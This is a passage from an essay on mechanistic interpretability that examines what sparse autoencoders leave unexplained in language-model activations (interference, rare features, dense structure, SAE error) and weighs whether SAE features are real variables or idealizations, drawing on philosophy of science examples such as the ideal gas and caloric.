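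$$\sqrt{64} \times \frac{1}{64} = \sqrt{\frac{64}{4096}} = 0.125.$$

An active feature therefore reads as about 1, give or take 0.125. If the layer stores 13 million features and 64 are active, about 400 inactive ones will also read above 0.5 by chance. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.66 reduces these false readings to about one and still catches nearly all the active features.

This error in the probe's reading looks like random noise, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, but the 64 active features determine it completely. A researcher can test whether a reading error is interference by estimating the other active features, using their overlaps with the probe to calculate their contribution to the reading, and subtracting it. If the error is interference, most of it should disappear.

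Garg and colleagues' bounds require every reading to be accurate even for the worst combination of active features, which is much stricter than requiring a small typical error. In their construction with random directions, guaranteeing an error below 0.5 with 13 million features and 64 active requires about 1.1 million dimensions. Adding a threshold to each probe doesn't help much. Reading the features with a non-linear method lowers the requirement to about 800 dimensions times an unspecified constant, so 4,096 might be enough.

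Interference is an error in reading a feature's activity from an activation, so an activation that is an exact sum of features contains none. Interference enters the remainder only if the SAE's encoder misjudges how active its atoms are. If the encoder picks the right 64 atoms but gets each activity wrong by 0.125, the squared error is about $64 \times 0.125^2 = 1$, or 1.6% of the activation's squared length of about 64. Real features may overlap more than random directions do, and choosing the wrong atoms would add error. Still, the calculation suggests that simple interference explains only a small part of the remainder, which fits the small gains Engels and colleagues got from a better encoder.

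### Very rare features

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that most features may be too rare for an SAE to find. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. If each place has its own feature, the model must have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or over a billion. He added that there may be features for memorized passages, and that features below some frequency may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

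Claude's knowledge of many rare facts doesn't show that each fact has its own direction. Claude might recognise a coffee shop from a combination of features for San Francisco, coffee and the words in the shop's name, with the rest of its knowledge spread through the weights. Smith's chess program follows a rule it doesn't store anywhere, which is a reason not to assume one feature per fact. Researchers could test this directly with text full of local coffee shops, so that the rare features become common. They could then look for a direction for one shop in the unexplained part of the activations, and check whether changing it alters the model's answers about where the shop is.

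Enough rare features would also have to be active at once to account for the part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained. Suppose all features are perpendicular and equally intense, and an SAE's 60 active atoms explain 80% of an activation. Explaining the other 20% would take 15 more active features. If these came from a pool of 1.3 billion equally rare features, each would be active about once in 87 million tokens. A feature for a particular coffee shop could plausibly be that rare, but it is harder to believe that an ordinary comma activates 15 such features. Some of the 15 might be features for particular phrases or memorized passages that contain the comma.

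Larger SAEs leave a smaller remainder, which is the best evidence for this hypothesis, but it doesn't show that they have found new features, because larger dictionaries also fit pure noise better. For example, random vectors in 768 dimensions have no structure to find, yet a dictionary of random atoms can still partly reconstruct them. If only the best atom can be active, it captures about 2% of a vector's squared length with 16 thousand atoms to choose from, and about 4% with 16 million.

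An SAE can also reconstruct activations well while recovering almost none of the true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms, explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so this failure isn't inevitable. But because it can happen, researchers need to check whether the new atoms in a larger dictionary respond to specific things and affect the output accordingly.

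### Dense structure

Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant in their scaling law might come from another kind of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. One candidate is dense structure, meaning variables that matter at most tokens. For example, a model may always need to track how far it is into a sentence.

A dense variable uses up one of an SAE's few active atoms at nearly every token. Training should give it an atom only if this reduces the error more than using the atom for another feature would. We therefore expect an SAE to learn a few strong dense variables and leave many weak ones in the remainder.

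Most SAEs contain some dense atoms, which Sun and colleagues define as atoms active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had regarded these as a training artifact. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense atoms. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms had no such effect, which suggests that the dense atoms depend on something in the activations.

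Many dense atoms come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense if a pair represents a variable that can be positive or negative, because an SAE's activities can't be negative, so each sign needs its own atom. Some pairs track the position in a sentence or paragraph. About a fifth of the dense atoms near the model's output favour or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

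Others seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with the most effective pairs, a language model judge could usually match the result to examples from the same passage. It labelled 2–5% of those cases unclear, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. If this interpretation is right, a direction can be useful to the model without having one fixed meaning.

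Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense atoms, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining test also can't show that a dense signal has a function, because strong but useless variation in the same subspace would produce the same result. The SAE has learned these atoms, so they are not part of its remainder, but they make it more plausible that the remainder contains weaker dense variables. One could look for them by giving an SAE a small extra channel exempt from the sparsity penalty, much as Engels and colleagues suggest.

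### Structure that a linear test misses

Curved representations can leave a remainder when an SAE covers them with too few atoms, and so can other non-linear structure. It would be a mistake to dismiss the nonlinear part of the remainder as noise because a linear regression can't predict it. Suppose an activation contains two independent signs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the remainder is their product:

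$$e = s_1 s_2.$$

The product is uncorrelated with both signs, so a linear regression predicts nothing. But anyone who knows the two signs knows the remainder exactly.

It is also a mistake to conclude that an SAE's remainder has structure because it can be predicted linearly from the activation. If an activation contains pure noise along one direction and the SAE ignores that direction, the remainder is the activation's component along it, which is a linear function of the activation. In the artificial tests by Engels and colleagues, noise added to the activations did show up mainly in the linearly predictable part of the remainder.

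The dense part of their model of the remainder covers both random noise and non-linear features such as onion codes, so their method can't separate the two. More flexible models might separate them if they can predict the remainder on new text. If they can't, the remainder could still contain structure that those models are unable to capture.

Olah similarly points out that the dimensions beyond a curve's first few principal components may keep nearby values distinguishable, as they seem to do for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts. So even if the curve looks clean in those first few components, the rest may not be noise.

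### Error made by the SAE

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how an SAE can itself create apparent structure. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain tokens, so a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance. The SAE can reconstruct that direction in many equally good ways.

For example, suppose the activation is $(12, 0)$. One SAE might reconstruct it from the atoms $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with activity 10. Another might use $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with activity 7.5. Both reconstructions are exact because the second coordinates cancel. Removing the first atom from the first SAE leaves $(6, -8)$, which has a large second coordinate where the activation had none.

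This seems to happen in real models. Delisle and Tan ranked the atoms of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. Of the top 50, about 47 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. In four models, they then removed only the part of each top atom's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. Removing that part alone caused 88–100% of the damage, as we would expect if removing an atom breaks a cancellation.

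Harm to the model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that a component means anything. This also applies to the remainder, since a random mixture of features with the same length as the remainder can do similar damage. Delisle and Tan also found that a small penalty on total activity raised the share of matching top atoms in GPT-2 from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction error, so reconstruction error couldn't have revealed the mismatch.

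The dominant direction can also make an SAE's error look negligible. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the direction before training cut this error by about a third. In the other models tested, the same change reduced it by only 1–5%, so this flaw in SAE training doesn't explain most of what SAEs miss.

### Variation without function

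Some useless variation is likely because, when features overlap, a weight that connects two of them also connects others slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a tentative analysis by Olah and colleagues, who found that such accidental connections can be as strong as useful ones. Each accidental connection would add a small, systematic but useless signal to the next layer.

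It is unclear how much of the remainder is like this. Adding back either its linear or its nonlinear part repairs a model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither is entirely useless. But either part could still contain a component that later layers ignore.

### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

The remainder probably has several sources, so an experiment would estimate how much each contributes. These comparisons would help to separate them:

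| Possible sources | Experiment | How the results would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features or dense structure | Give the SAE 50 extra dimensions that are exempt from the sparsity penalty. | Dense structure would make the remainder shrink on most text. With rare features, it would hardly shrink. |
| Rare features or curves | Train SAEs of increasing size on text about one narrow subject. | Rare features would produce atoms for separate items. Curves would produce atoms for neighbouring values of one variable. |
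| Rare features or SAE error | Retrain with other random starts, sparsity levels and SAE types. | The rarest features would be missing every time. SAE error would vary. |
| Rare features or useless variation | Swap the remainders of prompts about two coffee shops, then ask about the shops. | The answers would change only if the remainder held features for the shops. |
| Dense structure or curves | Compare the 50 extra dimensions with quadratic dictionary entries that have the same number of parameters. | Dense linear structure would favour the extra dimensions, and curves the quadratic entries. |
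| Dense structure or SAE error | Run PCA on the remainders of differently trained SAEs. | Dense structure would produce the same leading directions each time. |
| Dense structure or useless variation | Swap the dense part between prompts and let normalization respond. | A functional variable would change the model's answers or its confidence. |
| Curves or SAE error | Train an SAE on artificial sums of one-dimensional features. | If the remainder is as large as on real activations, SAE error is enough to explain it. |
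| Curves or useless variation | Move an activation along the suspected curve. | A functional curve would change the output in a matching order. |
| SAE error or useless variation | Restore the remainder one small subspace at a time. | Subspaces that never affect any output would be useless variation. Errors in features the model uses would matter. |

The test with artificial sums is the hardest to do well. The features would need realistic frequencies, intensities and overlaps, because Engels and colleagues found that sums of random vectors behaved quite differently from sums of SAE atoms. Using real SAE atoms avoids that problem but carries over any mistakes the first SAE made.

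## Approximation, idealization and the network's actual variables

If experiments like these show that part of the remainder is real structure, and no sum of a few directions can fit it, then the linear sparse picture is inexact, but its features could still be real. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes features as the fundamental units of a network's representations and compares them to the cells of an organism. An inexact theory can still be right about its units, as when early biologists correctly identified cells while misunderstanding much of what happens inside them.

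### Inexact descriptions and stand-in systems

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses the two words in his title for different things. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealization is another system, real or imaginary, with properties that inexactly describe the first. His example is a body that falls from rest through air with weak resistance. Its speed is

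$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\big(1 - e^{-kt}\big) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \dots,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the resistance. Take $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared and $k = 0.1$ per second. After one second, the simpler formula $v = gt$ gives 9.8 metres per second, and the true speed is 9.3. After ten seconds it gives 98, and the true speed is 62. As a formula for this body, $v = gt$ is an approximation. It is also the exact speed of a body falling in a vacuum, and that imaginary body is an idealization of the real one.

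By these definitions, an SAE's reconstruction is an approximation of an activation, while a network whose activations are exact sparse sums of directions is an idealization. Peng and colleagues start their theory from such a network.

Physicists can't build a perfect vacuum, but interpretability researchers can build something close to their idealization by inserting SAE reconstructions into a model. Whether the modified model is a good stand-in for the original depends on which property they are studying. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats. GPT-4 with reconstructions inserted may be a good stand-in for studying which topics an activation represents, but it is a poor one for studying how well GPT-4 predicts text, because the reconstructions make its predictions worse.

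Norton also warns that a good approximation doesn't always come with an idealization. As you stretch a sphere of radius 1 along one axis, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches $3\pi/4 \approx 2.36$. But the shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The number 2.36 describes very long ellipsoids well but isn't a property of the shape they approach.

Similarly, a reconstruction error that falls as dictionaries grow doesn't by itself show that SAEs are getting closer to the idealized network. The infinitely large SAE that Gao and colleagues described has no error, but it is only a list of activations, with no features that combine.

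### The ideal gas and its corrections

Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, includes the ideal gas among idealizations that everyone knows to be false. Its molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. For one mole of gas, pressure $p$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ then satisfy $pV = RT$, where $R$ is a constant. Van der Waals corrected both falsehoods:

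$$\Big(p + \frac{a}{V^2}\Big)(V - b) = RT.$$

Here $b$ allows for the space that the molecules take up, and $a$ for their attraction. With the standard values for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the two equations give these pressures:

| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar |
| 0.1 litres | 249 bar | 71 bar |

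The ideal gas law is off by 0.4% at 25 litres and by about 11% at 1 litre. At 0.1 litres it fails completely, because real carbon dioxide partly condenses at about 67 bar. An ideal gas can't condense, since its molecules don't attract one another.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin called one use of such falsehoods Galilean idealization. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* explains that scientists using it simplify a model to make calculation easier, on the condition that they can in principle replace the simplifications later. The constants $a$ and $b$ are such replacements.

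Scientists keep other simplifications on purpose. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as the intentional distortion of a theory, and one of his kinds, minimalist idealization, keeps only the factors that make a difference. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a similar defence of biological models that represent natural selection correctly but idealize migration and random drift. If migration and drift really are irrelevant, representing them correctly would hardly change the predictions. Likewise, the ideal gas model explains why halving the volume of a thin gas doubles its pressure, and adding $a$ and $b$ would only clutter that explanation.

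Both defences are available for linear sparse features. Under the Galilean defence, single directions are a first step, and researchers replace some of them with small subspaces when the evidence requires it. Under the minimalist defence, researchers keep single directions because what these leave out doesn't matter for the behaviour under study. That may be true when explaining why a model answers in French, but it is doubtful for verb agreement, where the error nodes seem to matter.

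It is also unclear what an idealized model explains. *Explanation by Idealized Theories* (2018) discusses Carl Hempel's classical account, on which we explain a fact by deducing it from laws and initial conditions. We can deduce a pressure of 24.9 bar at 1 litre from the ideal gas law, but the real gas has a different pressure. The corrections relate the deduced pressure to the real one. When an SAE circuit needs error nodes to match the model, those nodes only label the difference between the two, and we don't yet have a correction that relates them.

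### From misfit to "convenient approximation"

An anti-realist about features could argue as follows:

1. Dictionaries of sparse linear features never reproduce a language model's activations exactly, and what they miss affects the output.
2. If the features were the network's own variables, a good enough dictionary would miss nothing.
3. Therefore, the features aren't the network's own variables.
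4. The features are still useful for predicting and steering the network.
5. A useful description that doesn't consist of the network's own variables is only a convenient approximation.
6. Therefore, linear sparse features are only a convenient approximation.

Premise 1 is well supported for current SAEs, but it concerns the dictionaries people have managed to train, and a poor dictionary can miss features that are present in the network.

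Premise 2 is false because a true account can be incomplete. Suppose an activation is $3\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\mathbf{u}$ lies on a curve that no small set of directions fits well. A dictionary that contains only $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ misses 1/14 of the squared length, or about 7%. Later layers might still read exactly those two directions, so the misfit is evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ aren't real.

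The anti-realist can repair premise 2 by pointing to atoms that are themselves wrong, such as those tilted by a badly chosen L0 or the "algebra" atom that absorbs part of "math". In these cases, the network's variable is probably something other than the atom. But this argument is about particular atoms, and it doesn't apply to a direction for French that passes every test.

Premise 4 combines evidence of different strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can steer sentiment, and one that the model itself uses to decide sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. A feature that passes the third test is more than useful, and calling it a convenience would need a further argument.

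Premise 5 overlooks the possibility that an inexact description picks out something real. Norton's example is caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was made of. Anti-realists say the word referred to nothing and that caloric theory was merely an approximation. Realists can say that "caloric" referred to what we now call heat, in situations where heat and work aren't converted into each other. Similarly, an atom labelled "Tuesday" could refer to part of a ring even if the researcher who labelled it knew nothing about rings.

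The argument therefore doesn't refute realism about features in general. Success doesn't establish realism either, as Smith's nine combinations of colour and shape show.

### Redefining "feature"

In his July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah responded to the circular features by giving up one-dimensionality and keeping linearity. He thought most methods would adapt and the work might even get easier. He also defended changing definitions as research proceeds, citing *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book about how mathematicians revise their concepts in response to counterexamples.

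Smith is more suspicious of such changes. Replying to a reader of his essay, he said someone could probably restate the circles in terms of single directions by adding "a lot of epicycles", the extra circles that astronomers once used to save the theory that the planets orbit the Earth. He said a vaguer definition of "feature" could also save the hypothesis, and that this is a common move. He values the strong feature hypothesis because it is easy to attack. If "feature" came to mean whatever researchers find, the hypothesis couldn't be wrong and we would learn nothing about networks from it.

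The danger is easy to demonstrate. Suppose a feature may fill a subspace with any number of dimensions. Then GPT-2 Small's activations have a perfect description with a single feature, which is always active, has 768 dimensions and takes the activation itself as its value:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{V}\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{V} = I, \quad \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{x}.$$

The remainder is zero and L0 is 1, but we have learned nothing.

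A redefinition is acceptable if we can still say what would refute the new version:

| What counts as a feature | What would refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| One direction with an intensity | A variable that the network uses as a whole and that needs two or more dimensions |
| A few dimensions, with addition and scaling | A code in which a longer vector means something different |
| Any subspace and any function | Nothing |

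Olah's version belongs in the middle row. It makes a real prediction, which the onion codes in small recurrent networks contradict if we apply it to every neural network. Smith's charge isn't fair to Olah, who said in advance that this result would force researchers to start again. It would be fair if someone responded to the onion codes by dropping the scaling condition as well. Olah's version is still incomplete because it sets no limit on the number of dimensions, which Engels and colleagues tried to supply with their definition of irreducible features.

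### The arrangement of the atoms

Jake Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still leave something out. Suppose a colleague has only a verbal description of each feature in a layer and knows when it is active. According to the superposition hypothesis, feature directions overlap only because the space is too small for all of them to be perpendicular. The colleague should then be able to assign the features random, nearly perpendicular directions and get a layer that works just as well.

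Mendel argues that this would fail, because the placement of the directions matters. Suppose the seven days of the week lie in order on a ring, and a later layer finds the next day by rotating the ring by one seventh of a turn. If the vectors for Tuesday and Friday were swapped, the dictionary would have the same features, active on the same texts with the same intensities, and the same L0 and reconstruction error, but the later layer would now compute Friday as the day after Monday.

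Mendel rejects the option of also sending your colleague the full table of directions, because nobody understands what is in it, so it explains no more than a copy of the network's weights would. Two-dimensional maps of SAE atoms also show related atoms close together. If the descriptions had captured everything, such a map should look random.

One possible reply is that the explanation could include the correlations between features. A reader of the post objected that this assumes nearly everything that needs explaining, since the full set of correlations almost determines the arrangement. The mathematics of rings supports that objection. But a short rule for the correlations would explain the arrangement, and Karkada and colleagues have one for the months in word embeddings.

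Mendel considers whether future work might produce only a separate explanation for each circle or cluster, a general theory of arrangement added to superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition. He leans towards replacement, and he explains how SAEs could work well even if their atoms aren't the network's variables. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how different their meanings are, sentences about blue things would form a cluster, as would sentences about boats, and a sentence about a blue boat would lie near both. These clusters would exist because the world contains blue things and boats, whatever variables the space was built from. If training an SAE is partly a form of clustering, the SAE would find them.

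This is a serious alternative to realism, but Mendel offers it as a thought experiment, not a worked-out theory. He accepts that it gets harder to defend as SAEs improve, because any rival theory has to explain their success.

### Would success be a miracle?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend realism by applying an argument of Hilary Putnam's twice. Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

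They argue that a trained network's accurate predictions about data it has never seen would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the world. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as the variables in the network's computation, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher thinks they do, a mismatch with the ideal explanation would be another miracle.

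The argument about the network doesn't favour linear features over other kinds, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that they aren't committed to linear features. A network that stored everything on curves could predict new data just as well, as could one with unstored rules like those of Smith's chess program. The argument also doesn't show that only one description of a network's variables is correct, since the network's success is compatible with more than one.

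The argument about explanations is more useful, but its strength depends on how often wrong descriptions pass the test. Suppose one in ten candidate descriptions matches the network's real variables, and 95% of matching descriptions pass. If 20% of the others also pass, then out of 1,000 candidates, 95 matching and 180 non-matching ones pass, so a description that passes has only a 35% chance of being right. If just 1% of the others pass, that chance rises to 91%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier formal version of Putnam's argument left out such base rates, and they refer readers to a version that includes them.

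SAEs can explain a large share of the variance while missing almost all the true features, so explained variance is an easy test. Harder tests include moving Mistral's representation of the weekday to a calculated point and predicting further boundary heads in Haiku before finding them.

This argument doesn't support realism about whole dictionaries, because they fit the activations imperfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the activations at each layer, and they concede that some explanations match less well and noticeably change a model's performance when they replace part of it. Their example of a good match is a small network trained on modular addition. They also say that the statistical tests researchers use may be far too weak. The argument still supports realism about particular variables that have passed hard tests, but several of the best examples are curves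 or circles, not single directions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability as explanation in terms of real entities, in contrast to explanations that may rely on idealizations. On that definition, researchers who treat SAE features as an idealization aren't doing mechanistic interpretability. That seems too strict, since much of physics would fail a similar requirement.

### What a defender of the idealization owes

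The ideal gas is a respectable idealization because physicists can say where it works, why it works there, and what corrections it needs. Anyone who defends linear sparse features as an idealization should be able to do the same for them.

An analysis can correct some errors of the linear sparse description by replacing single directions with small subspaces, or by letting the normalization divisor vary instead of treating it as constant. But each ring or curve has so far needed its own investigation, whereas the van der Waals constants $a$ and $b$ correct the pressure of a gas at every volume in the table. For much of the activation that remains unexplained, there are only competing hypotheses about what a correction would have to include.

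The range where the approximation holds is harder to state. For gases it depends mainly on density. The closest equivalent here may be the number of active features relative to the width of the layer, which determines the typical interference between random directions. This ratio would give a usable limit if anyone knew how many features are active in a real model. The limit also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that nobody can interpret a network except "at a given scale of precision", and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. An SAE that is precise enough for steering may be useless for guaranteeing that a model never does something.

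The picture works partly because layers read the residual stream through dot products, which makes information stored along directions easy for them to use. Peng and colleagues help explain why SAEs would find the right directions. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums, a dictionary with too few atoms still recovers the most common true features, given the right sparsity and suitably varied data. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word such as "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical once the data include each without the other.

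The theory led to a testable prediction that SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share features. In the two text-embedding models Peng and colleagues studied, 26–59% of SAE features matched between pairs of training sets. For PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. They also predicted that a broad feature that disappears as a dictionary grows should return in an even larger one. They found this in some hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, where recovery at every level was best with dictionaries of 65,000 or 131,000 atoms.

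The return of broad features is the more impressive result, since many researchers had expected features only to become narrower. Shared features are weaker evidence for realism, because Mendel's clusters of blue things and boats would also appear in many kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also cautions that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning. None of these results shows that the models compute with the features.

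A better test would use networks whose variables are known. Mendel suggests training a network to imitate a logic circuit, working out by hand how the network does this, and checking whether an SAE finds the same variables. If the SAE found them, that would count against the idea that SAEs succeed merely by clustering.

### Manifolds as the next idealization

Replacing atoms with manifolds would correct some of the picture's faults by explaining why the weekday atoms come in order and why several atoms share one character count. The atom theory would keep some of its successes, as caloric theory did on the realist reading. An atom for counts from 35 to 55 would still refer to a stretch of the curve, though one that mixes two unrelated features because L0 was badly chosen would refer to nothing in particular.

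But a smooth curve is an idealization too. Gurnee and colleagues drew theirs through average activations, and individual activations scatter around it. Manifolds are also open to Smith's objection, because a smooth curve can pass through any seven points. A researcher who reports a manifold should be able to say what result would have counted against it.

The curve is probably closer than the atoms to what Haiku uses for its character count, given how the boundary heads work. For Llama's weekdays, seven rays describe the model's responses at least as well as a continuous ring does. The model of activations as sums of points on manifolds still assumes exact addition and a small number of active parts, so it could fail in the same way as the linear sparse model if a network used an onion code or if part of its knowledge had no separate representation.
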